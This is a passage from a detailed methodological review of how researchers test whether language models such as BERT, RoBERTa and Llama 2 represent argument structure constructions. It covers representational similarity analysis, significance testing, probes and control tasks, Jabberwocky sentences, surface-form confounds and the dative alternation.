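The 800 sentences in Liu and Wu's study form 319,600 pairs. An ordinary significance test assumes that the distances for these pairs are independent, so a correlation of just 0.004 would count as significant. But each sentence appears in 799 pairs, and if it is unusually long, its distances to all the other sentences may be large. A published review of *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* criticises one of the paper's simulations for ignoring this kind of dependence.

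Shuffling the sentence labels in one matrix solves the problem because it moves whole rows and columns, which keeps each sentence's distances together. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the one with the original labels.

This test can't produce a low p-value with too few sentences. The four in the example can form two pairs in only three ways, with correlations of 0.83, 0 and −0.83, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven items, and their software requires 20. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, the lowest possible p-value depends on the number of different groupings. Eight sentences, four for each of two constructions, have 35 groupings and a lowest possible p-value of 0.029. Sixteen sentences, four for each of four constructions, have about 2.6 million groupings.

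In the EEG study from the previous section, the accuracy with which a classifier distinguishes two constructions can serve as the distance between them, so the six accuracies form a dissimilarity matrix. Its correlation is 0.97 with a hypothesis matrix that has 1 where one construction ends at the object and the other continues, and 0 elsewhere. This fits the explanation that the classifiers detected where sentences end, but with only four constructions, the p-value again can't be lower than 1/3. Comparing individual sentences would be a better test, because the 200 sentences that people heard form 19,900 pairs, and BERT could process the same sentences.

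A low p-value doesn't rule out confounds. If every caused-motion sentence contains a preposition, shuffling the labels breaks their link with the preposition as well as with the construction, so the result is significant whichever is responsible. Shuffling also can't show that one hypothesis fits better than another. As Nili and colleagues explain, it simulates the case where neither hypothesis is related to the distances, but the comparison requires the case where both fit equally well. They suggest resampling the items many times and checking whether the difference in fit persists.

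### Syntax trees, subjects and main verbs

The first RSA studies of syntax in BERT used hypotheses about phrase structure and grammatical relations. Chrupała and Alishahi took 2,002 English sentences from a collection of web texts with hand-checked syntax trees. They replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder and measured the similarity of two trees by how many fragments they shared. They correlated these similarities with those between [CLS] vectors from a 24-layer version of BERT. For comparison, they used word counts and InferSent, an older network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

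| Sentence vector | Correlation, large fragments count less | Correlation, all fragments count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The word counts ignore word order, yet they reach more than half of BERT's score in the more lenient comparison, presumably because sentences with similar function words tend to have similar structures. The stricter comparison is better evidence because only the trained networks have clearly positive correlations in it. BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22.

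Chrupała and Alishahi recommend looking at the difference between the trained and untrained networks, because an untrained network's correlation is not always zero. In a separate test on arithmetic expressions, an untrained network had a correlation of −0.33 with the syntax trees, while a network trained to rewrite the expressions had a correlation of 0.53.

A tree matrix would be a useful control for a construction matrix. "The chef cut the cake into slices" is resultative and "The cat chased the mouse into the garden" is caused-motion, but their trees are almost the same. If the construction matrix still helped to explain the distances between such sentences after the tree matrix was added to the regression, phrase structure could not account for its contribution.

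Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, tested whether BERT's last-layer vectors for "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" reflected the subject ("doctors") more than the nearer noun ("cars"). They directly compared three hypotheses, each represented by a standard word vector for the verb joined to one for a noun: the subject, the other noun or a random noun that was not in the sentence. Every hypothesis included the verb, so any difference between them had to come from the noun.

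The correlations were 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for the random noun. Lepori and McCoy interpret only the differences between these correlations, because half of each hypothesis vector represents a noun, which surely exaggerates that noun's influence. They also tested pronouns in two sentence types with the nouns in opposite orders. In both, the pronoun's vector reflected the noun it referred to more than the other noun, so a general preference for the first or nearest noun can't explain the result.

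Their significance tests are less convincing. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences from a set of fewer than 1,900, so each sentence appeared in about 11 samples on average. Because the samples overlap heavily, their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold for other sentences.

In a third experiment, Lepori and McCoy compared [CLS] vectors with the individual content words of simple sentences such as "The person moves a lamp". The main verb had the highest correlation for all four sentence types (0.22 to 0.31), while the subject's was at most 0.11. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that sentences group by construction more than by verb, because Lepori and McCoy analysed each sentence type separately. The construction therefore hardly varied, as in Healy and Miller's original sorting experiment.

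### Verb classes, word classes and artificial languages

More recent studies have used RSA to follow how linguistic structure develops during training. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined the input vectors of two models, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, at 339 points in their training. One hypothesis matrix came from VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the arguments they take and the patterns they can alternate between. In Pythia, the correlation with VerbNet classes peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level.

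None of these RSA studies tests argument structure constructions directly, but the VerbNet comparison comes closest. A verb's input vector can reflect which constructions the verb tends to occur in, but not which one a given sentence uses. If "lend" has an input vector similar to that of "give", a probe trained on sentences with "give" may label a sentence with "lend" as ditransitive based on the type of verb rather than the construction. Keeping the test verbs out of the training set would not prevent this.

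Papadimitriou and Prince expected low correlations, because a vector that matched a 0/1 matrix perfectly would contain only verb class. They compared the VerbNet result with results for random classes of the same sizes, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of word frequency from those of other features. Their best-fitting syntactic hypothesis combined word classes with dictionary tags such as "transitive". They chose the weights for this combination themselves, though a regression could have estimated them from the data.

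Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, compared two hypotheses about simpler word vectors, built by counting or predicting which words occur together. Each vector represents a word in one grammatical relation, such as "dog" as a subject. To remove the word's identity, they subtracted from each vector the word's average over all its relations. A verb-by-construction study could likewise subtract each verb's average over the constructions.

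They then averaged the vectors for each relation. In four sets of vectors, the distances between relations correlated at 0.46 to 0.60 with differences in the word classes of the connected words, but at −0.09 to −0.13 with differences in the word classes of the words themselves. They tested the gap between these correlations by shuffling labels, which Nili and colleagues advise against for comparing hypotheses, but a gap of more than 0.55 is unlikely to depend on the choice of test.

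The negative correlations may have the same cause as the verb's lack of effect in the four-sentence example. Even if the words' own classes had no effect, a correlation of about −0.2 between the two hypothesis matrices would be enough to produce the negative values. The ratio of the two correlations should then be similar in all four sets of vectors, and it ranges only from −0.17 to −0.21. Fitting both hypotheses together would show whether this explanation is correct.

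In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in three artificial languages and tested two overlapping hypotheses. In the simplest language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always had the label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels, and there were 800 inputs. One hypothesis matrix counted how many attributes two inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether they had the same label. The correlation with the shared-attribute matrix rose early in training, in some models almost to 1, and later fell as the correlation with the label matrix increased.

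Inputs with the same label always share both attributes, so the hypotheses are hard to tell apart. A network that placed all eight labels equally far apart, with red circles no closer to red squares than to blue stars, would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the matrix of shared attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed all pairs with the same label and recalculated the correlation. The correlation still rose early and fell later, which shows that for a time the networks placed different labels closer together when they shared a colour or shape.

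The same check would help with constructions. In Liu and Wu's sentences from fiction, one could remove every pair of sentences that shares a verb and see whether the remaining ditransitives were still closer to one another than to other sentences. This would not help with the *way* construction, because its sentences share the word "way" whatever the verb.

### When another feature produces the same distances

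RSA compares patterns of distances, and very different features can produce similar patterns. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. They constructed two systems that process points on a plane, one that measures similarity by the distance between two points and another that uses the angle between their directions. In a set of points representing birds and bicycles, points that were close in distance also tended to be close in angle, and the two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. In a set representing dogs and airplanes, distance and angle weren't related in this way, and the correlation was low even though the systems were the same.

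An effect of sentence length can be mistaken for an effect of construction in the same way. If a model's distances between sentences from the GPT-4 templates reflected only differences in word count, they would correlate at about 0.65 with the construction matrix, given equal numbers of sentences for each construction.

Adding sentence length to the regression would help here, because transitives and ditransitives differ in construction but not in length. However, Dujmović and colleagues argue that removing the effects of known confounds may not be enough when the inputs are complex and unknown confounds may remain. Sentences are complex in this sense. Even with length in the regression, the number of determiners still distinguishes the transitive template from the ditransitive one.

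Nili and colleagues accept that finding one hypothesis that fits is "a very low bar", since many hypotheses will explain some of the variation. They propose comparing many hypotheses and estimating how well the best possible one could do, given the noise in the data. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues later recommended changing the test items in ways that theory suggests, in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024). Crossing verbs with constructions is one way to do this, and researchers could also vary sentence length and prepositions independently of the construction.

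### What a low correlation can hide

A low correlation is also difficult to interpret. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) found that networks represent some features much more strongly than others that matter just as much for their output. The more strongly represented features tend to be simpler or learned earlier. When the paper used RSA to compare networks trained to output different pairs of features, the correlations did not simply reflect how many features two networks had in common.

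The distortion could be large. Suppose that a model relies equally on tense and construction, that each has two equally common values, and that tense accounts for nine times as much of the variance in the vectors as construction does. If nothing else varied, the squared distances between vectors would correlate at 0.99 with a tense matrix but only 0.11 with a construction matrix. Fitting both matrices together would show that construction has an effect, but its smaller coefficient would still wrongly suggest that the model relies on it less than on tense.

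One response is to let the analysis learn which differences to count. Chrupała and Alishahi described each sentence by its similarity to 200 reference sentences, once using the vectors and once using the syntax trees. They then trained a regression to predict the tree similarities from the vector similarities. BERT's score on the lenient comparison rose from 0.32 to 0.70, but the score for word counts also rose, from 0.18 to 0.50. The method is therefore more sensitive but has a much higher baseline.

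Two systems can even contain exactly the same information and have different matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that respond to directions around a circle, each covering half of it. If all four preferred directions rotate together, a linear readout can still recover every direction perfectly, but the similarity between the responses to two directions a quarter-turn apart varies between 0 and 0.5, depending on the rotation. Two language models with different matrices could therefore be equally good at distinguishing constructions, though it is unclear how often this happens, because sentences have no obvious equivalent of rotation.

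High similarity is more informative than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as the similarity between two systems' representations approached 1, the probability that they supported nearly equal accuracy also approached 1, but systems with low similarity often performed equally well too. This result is compatible with the mimic effect, because two systems can make the same information available while computing it differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard similarity measures can't show whether two networks share the same circuits.

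The guarantee also applies only when both systems being compared perform a task. A matrix of 0s and 1s for constructions doesn't perform one, so the guarantee doesn't cover a close match with it.

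## Ruling out shared words and surface form

Representational similarity analysis can correct for sentence length or shared words only if they vary independently of the construction, which depends on how researchers choose their sentences. Each of the usual designs removes one or two such cues but leaves others.

| Cue | Example | Design that removes it | What the design leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
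| Content words | Ditransitives often mention gifts and messages | Fill the pattern with random or invented words | Function words, word endings, length and word order |
| Function words | "Into" occurs only in the caused-motion sentences | Use the same function words in every construction | Content words and word order |
| Length | Caused-motion sentences are the longest | Give every sentence the same number of words | Word classes and function words |
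| Sequence of word classes | Only the resultatives end in an adjective | Pair sentences with the same sequence but different constructions | Content words |
| Verbs that favour one pattern | "Give" is usually ditransitive | Use every verb equally often in every construction | Everything except the verb |
| Verbs that a probe has memorised | "Send" was always ditransitive in training | Test the probe on new verbs | Similarities between the old verbs and the new ones |

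The GPT-4 templates in the BERT study allowed most of these cues at once, including different word lists for each construction.

Removing one surface cue often introduces another. "She put the book on the table" is caused-motion, while "She read the book on the table" is transitive. The two sentences have the same length, function words and sequence of word classes, but the construction can be identified from the verb alone. Using the same verbs in every construction removes that cue, but then the sentences usually have to differ in form.

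No pair of different sentences can remove every surface cue, but an ambiguous sentence comes closest because its words are the same under both readings. "She found him a good teacher" is ditransitive after "Tom wanted to learn French", but after "She had watched Tom's lessons" it means that she thought Tom taught well. If a model's vectors for the ambiguous sentence differed between the two readings, the difference could only come from the sentence before it.

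### What a verb reveals without a sentence

Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018), in *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, measured how well a verb's vector predicts which syntactic patterns the verb allows. They used 515 verbs and two sets of vectors, each with one fixed vector per verb regardless of the surrounding sentence. One set came from a language model trained on 100 million words. The other, GloVe, came from counts of which words occur near each other in 6 billion words of text. For each pattern, they trained a small neural network to predict whether a verb allowed it, then tested the network on verbs not used in training.

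They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth.

| Pattern | Example | Language-model vectors | GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double object | Liz gave the boy a gift | 0.48 | 0 |
| Prepositional dative | Liz gave a gift to the boy | 0.32 | 0 |
| "With" pattern | Sue loaded the truck with wood | 0.65 | 0.59 |
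| Locative pattern | Sue loaded wood onto the truck | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Intransitive change of state | The vase dropped | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The two scores are zero because the network gave every verb the more common answer. Kann and colleagues suspect that their data had too few examples of these patterns.

The language model could predict moderately well from the verb alone whether the double-object pattern was possible. A probe could therefore label many natural sentences correctly without any information about their structure, even if researchers tested it only on new verbs, as Kissane and colleagues did.

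Pairing every verb with every construction prevents shared verbs from making sentences cluster by construction, but it excludes verbs such as "give" and "put", which do not fit all four constructions in the sorting experiment. The results then apply only to versatile verbs such as "cut" and "kick".

Content words can remain a cue even in carefully built sentences. Kann and colleagues also wrote nearly 10,000 sentences whose acceptability depended only on whether the verb permitted the pattern, and trained classifiers on the sentence vectors. Their best score by far, 0.75, was for verbs with an understood body part, as in "Ada clapped her hands". They suggest this pattern was easy to recognise because "clap" and "hands" often occur together.

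### Random words in the pattern

Johnson and Goldberg (2013) had people read nonsense sentences such as "He daxed her the norp" and then decide whether a string of letters was a real word. People recognised "gave" faster after a sentence whose pattern matched its meaning. Li and colleagues adapted this experiment for RoBERTa, using randomly chosen real words instead of invented ones because a model may behave erratically with tokens that were not in its training data.

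They generated 5,000 sentences for each of four constructions. One of them, the removal construction, replaced the transitive of their sorting experiment.

| Construction | Template | Example | Frequent verb | Rarer verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | S/he V-ed him/her the N | She traded her the epicenter | gave | handed |
| Resultative | S/he V-ed it Adj | He cut it seasonal | made | turned |
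| Caused-motion | S/he V-ed it on the N | He registered it on the diamond | put | placed |
| Removal | S/he V-ed it from him/her | He declined it from her | took | removed |

For each sentence, Li and colleagues took the random verb's vector from the second-to-last layer. They measured its Euclidean distance to an average vector for each of the four frequent verbs, computed from that verb's uses in 4 million words of British text. If the ditransitive adds a meaning of transfer, "traded" in "She traded her the epicenter" should be closer to "gave" than to "made", "put" or "took".

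The matching verb was nearest on average for all four constructions. With the rarer verbs, it was sometimes second nearest. Matching verbs were significantly closer than the others with both sets of verbs (p < 0.001), and standardising the dimensions hardly changed the result.

The study had 20,000 sentences but only four templates and four verbs in each set. If each construction's nearest verb were chosen at random, all four would match once in 256 times. The matching verb would rank first or second for all four constructions once in 16 times, so the ranking of the rarer verbs is weak evidence by itself.

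Every random verb was equally likely in every construction, so the verbs' own meanings can't explain the result, though the function words could. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "on" and "from" may be hints, but argue that the ditransitive and resultative templates have no such informative words. However, only the ditransitive has "him" or "her" straight after the verb, and only the resultative has neither "the" nor a preposition. Many ordinary English sentences begin "She gave him the" or "He made it clear", so these words are good clues to which verb usually goes there.

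Li and colleagues' most important caveat is that the vector for "gave" reflects the verb's usual syntax as well as its meaning. They cite an estimate that 87% of uses of "give" are ditransitive. "Traded" might therefore be close to "gave" because both have two noun phrases after them, even if RoBERTa has not linked that pattern to transfer.

RoBERTa's training suggests a related explanation. The model is trained to predict the original words in text where some words have been hidden or, less often, replaced with random ones. "She traded her the epicenter" looks like a sentence in which "traded" has randomly replaced "gave". Near the top of the model, the vector for "traded" may partly encode the most likely original word.

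Johnson and Goldberg's experiment had a third set of verbs that could have helped to separate meaning from syntax. One of them, "transferred", means much the same as "gave" but rarely occurs in the ditransitive. People also recognised the verbs in this set faster after a matching sentence, though the effect was weaker than for the other two sets. Li and colleagues left the set out because another of its verbs, "ousted", is very rare. They could have kept "transferred", which would have been the best test of their ditransitive result.

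Random combinations of real words can also make sense. "He flew her the donut", another of the study's examples, could describe a delivery by air. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) examined existing collections of supposedly anomalous sentences and found that many made sense even without context, while few were impossible to interpret. Some Jabberwocky sentences may therefore get a meaning from their words. These meanings should average out over thousands of random combinations, but they make individual examples unreliable.

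### Invented words

Replacing real words with invented ones removes more of a sentence's meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used this method in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* to test probes for syntax trees. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English sentences, then replaced many of the content words in the test sentences with invented words that had the same grammatical endings. The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

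Both probes did worse on all three models (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa). One probe predicted which words are directly connected in the tree, and its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. For BERT, its accuracy was still 20.4 points higher than that of the best baseline, which used word vectors without context.

The other probe predicted how many steps apart two words are in the tree. Its score was the correlation between predicted and actual distances, which the researchers compared with a baseline that always used the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from connecting each word to the next.

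Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had learned from ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful clue to structure, so they may have relied on meaning even if the hidden states also contained purely syntactic information. It would be fairer to train the probes on invented words too, but the researchers did not have enough of them. Tokenizers also tend to split invented words into unusual fragments, which could disturb the hidden states. A probe trained on ordinary ditransitives could lose accuracy on sentences like "He daxed her the norp" for the same reasons.

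A high score on Jabberwocky sentences should also be compared with a baseline. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how similarly different language models represent the same inputs. The study varied whether the inputs had meaningful words and whether they had sentence structure, using 750 inputs of each kind. Ordinary sentences, which have both, produced the most similar representations.

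| | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Real words without sentence structure | 0.38 |
| Invented words with sentence structure | 0.34 |
| Invented words without sentence structure | 0.31 |

Sentence structure adds only 0.03 when the words are invented. Without the last row, a reader could wrongly credit the whole 0.34 to structure. For constructions, the equivalent baseline would shuffle the words of each Jabberwocky sentence so that no recognisable pattern remains.

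### What control tasks can and can't detect

A probe might also score well because it has memorised which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In a control task for part-of-speech tagging, "ran" might always be labelled a preposition and "dog" an adverb. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

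Hewitt and Liang applied this to hidden states from ELMo.

| Probe and layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better at parts of speech but far better at memorising random labels. The linear probe is therefore the better choice, though its 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows that it can also memorise a lot. Layer 1 had higher accuracy but layer 2 had higher selectivity, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

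In a control task for constructions, one could give each verb a random construction label and train the probe to predict it. High accuracy would show that the probe can memorise verbs. Memorisation matters most when the same verbs occur in the training and test sentences and each verb favours one construction. If all the test verbs are new, the probe can do no better than chance on the control task, so selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task) adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

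Selectivity can't detect confounds. Suppose that "into" appears in every caused-motion sentence and nowhere else, that each of the other three constructions also has its own identifying word, and that a probe identifies the construction 95% of the time. If the probe scores 30% on random verb labels, its selectivity is 65 points, even if it relies entirely on those words. High selectivity rules out only memorisation, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

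*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control task cleanly measures what a probe learns by itself. The paper's probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. To learn these labels, a probe needs information about which word is present, and hidden states contain that information. This complicates the usual reasoning that the probe must have learned the labels by itself because hidden states can't contain them. Hewitt and Liang offer a similar explanation for the difference between their two layers, suggesting that word identity may be easier to read from layer 1.

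### Three constructions with "so ... that"

Sentences with the same form but different constructions remove the cues that control tasks miss. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, found three constructions that share the sequence "so", adjective, "that", clause:

- **Causal excess:** "It was so big that it fell over." The size caused the fall.
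- **Affective:** "I was so happy that I was freed." Being freed caused the happiness.
- **Epistemic:** "I was so certain that I saw you." Neither part caused the other.

Many adjectives occur in more than one of these constructions. In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness causes the crying, so the sentence is an example of causal excess. The researchers collected 323 sentences with 212 adjectives from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, including 111 pairs in which the same adjective appeared in causal excess and in one of the other two constructions. They trained probes on last-layer vectors from Llama 2 and on sentence vectors from OpenAI's ada-002, and tested the probes on adjectives not in the training data.

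| Vector | Causal excess or epistemic | Causal excess or affective | Affective or epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002, sentence | 79.3% | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 2, sentence average | 86.5% | 86.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, adjective | 68.5% | 68.0% | 84.3% |

The sentence vectors distinguished causal excess from the other two constructions better than a baseline that only counted words, but the adjective vectors did not. Zhou and colleagues had expected an adjective's vector to reflect the direction of causation, but Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for "happy" can't reflect the later clause that determines the construction.

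A simpler explanation for the 84.3% score on affective versus epistemic sentences is that a probe can generalise from one feeling word to another. "Happy" and "proud" describe feelings, while "certain" describes a belief. As with verbs, the probe can identify the construction from the type of word, even when the particular word is new.

Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 what followed from the sentences. "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because the second sentence makes the crying the reason for the happiness. The models almost always accepted the inference, so they got fewer than 10% of these cases right, but about 90% for the other two constructions, where the inference is valid.

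### Better results with the same sentences

Many of these failures came from the method. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, used the same data with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than Llama 2. They hid the word "so" and recorded the probability RoBERTa gave it. Causal excess requires "so", whereas the other two constructions also allow "very" or no modifier. With a cutoff of 0.78, this probability alone correctly classified 272 of 277 sentences (98.2%) as causal excess or not, and almost any cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 worked nearly as well. This approach also exposed three mislabeled sentences and three invalid ones.

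Part of this success may come from grammar rather than meaning. "It was big that it fell over" is ungrammatical, so a "that" clause after "big" requires "so". "Happy" can take the clause with or without "so", which means a model needs to use what the clause describes and know, for example, that crying is a common effect of happiness and being freed is a common cause. Separate scores for the two kinds of adjective would show how much RoBERTa relies on such knowledge.

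In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) repeated the test on models trained on far less text. The score was the chance that a model gives "so" a higher probability in a randomly chosen causal excess sentence than in a randomly chosen sentence of the other two kinds, so guessing would score 50%. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 93.5%, and the best trained on 10 million scored 85.2%, compared with 99.4% for the larger version of RoBERTa. Two of the eight small models scored below 50%, so some models can learn the distinction from this much text, but not all do.

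Newer chat models have done better on questions about meaning, though not consistently. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1 did significantly worse when they had to assign different meanings to constructions with identical syntax. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested nine constructions with questions such as who gave and who received the gift in "N1 bought N2 a gift", where N1 and N2 stand for names. GPT-5 was accurate on most of the constructions, while open models with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some.

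A model can answer many of these questions from word order alone. In the ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative examples, the first person named always performs the action. Oba and Sugawara swapped the names, which removes any bias towards a particular name, but the first person named still performs the action. They also replaced words with invented ones, which lowered the models' scores substantially but not people's. So the models tested this way evidently owed part of their success to familiar words.

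### When probes confirm constructions that don't exist

All these designs start with constructions that linguists have identified. Dunn and Eida instead made up false ones. They had GPT-4 sort sentences under invented construction names, and they used k-means to split sentences with the same construction into two groups. Classifiers separated the k-means groups more accurately than they separated the real constructions.

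Dunn and Eida tested whether vocabulary or topic explained this by shuffling the words of each sentence, computing a vector for the shuffled version and subtracting it from the original vector. They then repeated the whole analysis on the resulting vectors, which should mostly reflect word order.

| | Original vectors | After subtracting the shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Real constructions | 0.88–0.93 | 0.79–0.87 |
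| False constructions | 0.94–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |

The scores are F-scores, which combine the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its choices that are right. K-means had left the passive in one group before, but now split it in two as well, with a score of 0.99. The real constructions became harder to identify, which suggests that shared words had helped to separate them, although subtracting a second vector also adds noise.

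Dunn and Eida report that sentence length alone could not explain the false groups, though they did not control for length when forming the groups. They looked for other differences by reading the sentences, but a difference in topic, style or noun phrase complexity could be hard to spot that way. Subtracting the shuffled version would not necessarily remove such a difference, because word order can affect the vectors of a long, formal sentence more than those of a short, simple one.

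They conclude that probing experiments can't yet count as evidence for a linguistic analysis, because the same methods would also confirm a wrong one. This doesn't follow from the k-means results alone, since the k-means groups came from the same vectors the classifier used, so it was bound to recover them. Linguists assign the real labels without looking at the vectors, so a probe's success in predicting them isn't guaranteed.

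A probe can still succeed with a label that linguists chose by mistake, if the label follows a strong difference between sentences. Suppose someone proposed that double-object sentences with a pronoun ("I faxed you the promotional") and those without one ("I give his case some thought") were different constructions. The groups differ visibly, so a probe would probably separate them and appear to confirm the proposal.

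Researchers need to compare a positive result with results for other ways of dividing the same sentences, such as by length, tense or the presence of a pronoun. If a probe predicts these properties just as accurately, its success with the construction shows only that the construction is one of many properties the vectors reflect. Comparing with random labels is not enough, because they don't correspond to any difference between the sentences.

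### Can a test remove meaning and still test a construction?

Even a perfect set of controls would face a conceptual problem, because a construction consists of both a form and a meaning. The argument has three premises:

1. A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning.
2. A test shows that a model represents a construction only if the result depends on the meaning as well as the form.
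3. Replacing the content words with random or invented ones removes the meaning.

Tests with Jabberwocky sentences can detect only form, such as word order and prepositions. Tests with ordinary sentences can detect more than form, but their results may be due to words the sentences share.

Constructionists reject the third premise. In their view, replacing a sentence's words with invented ones, as Jabberwocky sentences do, removes the words' meanings but not the construction's. Most people took "She mooped him something" to mean that she gave him something, though nobody had taught them the verb. If the construction has this meaning, Jabberwocky sentences are the best place to look for it, since nothing else in them can supply it.

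This supports Li and colleagues' choice of sentences, but not studies that only cluster Jabberwocky sentences or train probes on them. "She traded her the epicenter" and "He cut it seasonal" differ in form, so a model could separate them without learning what either pattern means. Such studies also need to measure meaning in some way, as Li and colleagues tried to do with "gave".

The pattern may have a meaning for people but not for the model. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* argues that predicting a hidden word often requires information about a construction's form but may rarely require its meaning. This 2023 review by Weissweiler and colleagues found consistent evidence that models recognise the forms of constructions. It found only one study that had tested meaning, on the comparative correlative ("the more, the merrier"), and that study found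 no evidence that models captured its meaning.

Constructionists could reply that a construction's meaning helps a model predict what comes after the sentence. After "She threw him the ball", the next sentence is more likely to be about him catching it than after "She threw the ball". A model that linked the ditransitive to transfer would predict such continuations better, including with verbs it had rarely seen in that pattern. How strongly training rewards this link is an empirical question.

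If someone accepts that "gave" and "handed" have similar vectors partly because they have similar meanings, they have no reason to reject the same kind of evidence for a sentence pattern. A more radical sceptic might reject the evidence in both cases, arguing that a model trained only on text can learn which words occur together but never what they mean.

Comparing different kinds of verbs could help to settle whether the vector for a made-up verb reflects the ditransitive's meaning or its form. "Transferred" and "donated" share the ditransitive's meaning but rarely appear in its form, while "called" and "named" can appear in that form without the meaning, as in "She called him the winner". Suppose the vector for "daxed" in "She daxed him the norp" were closer to "transferred" and "donated", after correcting for each verb's usual distance from other words. The usual syntax of those verbs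 could not explain the similarity. If the vector were closer to "called" and "named", form would be the better explanation.

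## Whether constructions are sharp categories or matters of degree

"She gave them a piano" and "She donated them a piano" have the same form and describe much the same event, but many English speakers find the second odd. If the ditransitive is a sharp category, both sentences belong to it equally, and the oddness comes from something else, such as a restriction on the verb. If membership is a matter of degree, the first sentence is a better example of the construction.

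If constructions are sharp categories, the hidden states of all grammatical ditransitives should lie equally far from those of sentences with a rival construction. Usage-based construction grammar, in which speakers learn constructions from the sentences they encounter, predicts that typical ditransitives will lie further from the rival than less typical ones. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that many tests of language models still assume that generalisations work like rules, for instance by checking only whether a sentence is acceptable.

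### What moves speakers towards each form

Most of the evidence comes from the dative alternation. English speakers can say "Susan gave the children toys", with a double object (another name for the ditransitive), or "Susan gave toys to the children", with a prepositional object. On one traditional account, the double object presents giving as a change of possession, and the prepositional form presents it as movement to a goal. This would explain why linguists accepted "That movie gave me the creeps" but rejected "That movie gave the creeps to me", since nothing moves from the movie to the speaker.

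Bresnan, Cueni and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting the Dative Alternation*, found counterexamples on the web to the usual dative patterns. Idioms with "give" favour the double object, but speakers also tend to put the longer phrase last, so a long recipient can outweigh the idiom, as in "give the creeps to people who hate spiders". Verbs such as "drag" favour the prepositional form, yet one writer used "dragged him a can of beer", which sounds natural because "him" is short and refers to someone already mentioned. "He dragged a guest a can of beer" sounds much worse.

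These influences are hard to separate because pronouns are short and definite and usually refer to people already mentioned. Bresnan and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model with 14 variables to all 2,360 datives from a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The model correctly predicted 94% of the speakers' choices.

Some linguists consider such results irrelevant to grammar, under the slogan "Grammar is grammar and usage is usage". On their view, the grammar allows both forms and speakers choose between them for other reasons. A language model has to learn those choices either way, because it is trained to predict what people write.

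### Ratings for 5,000 sentence pairs

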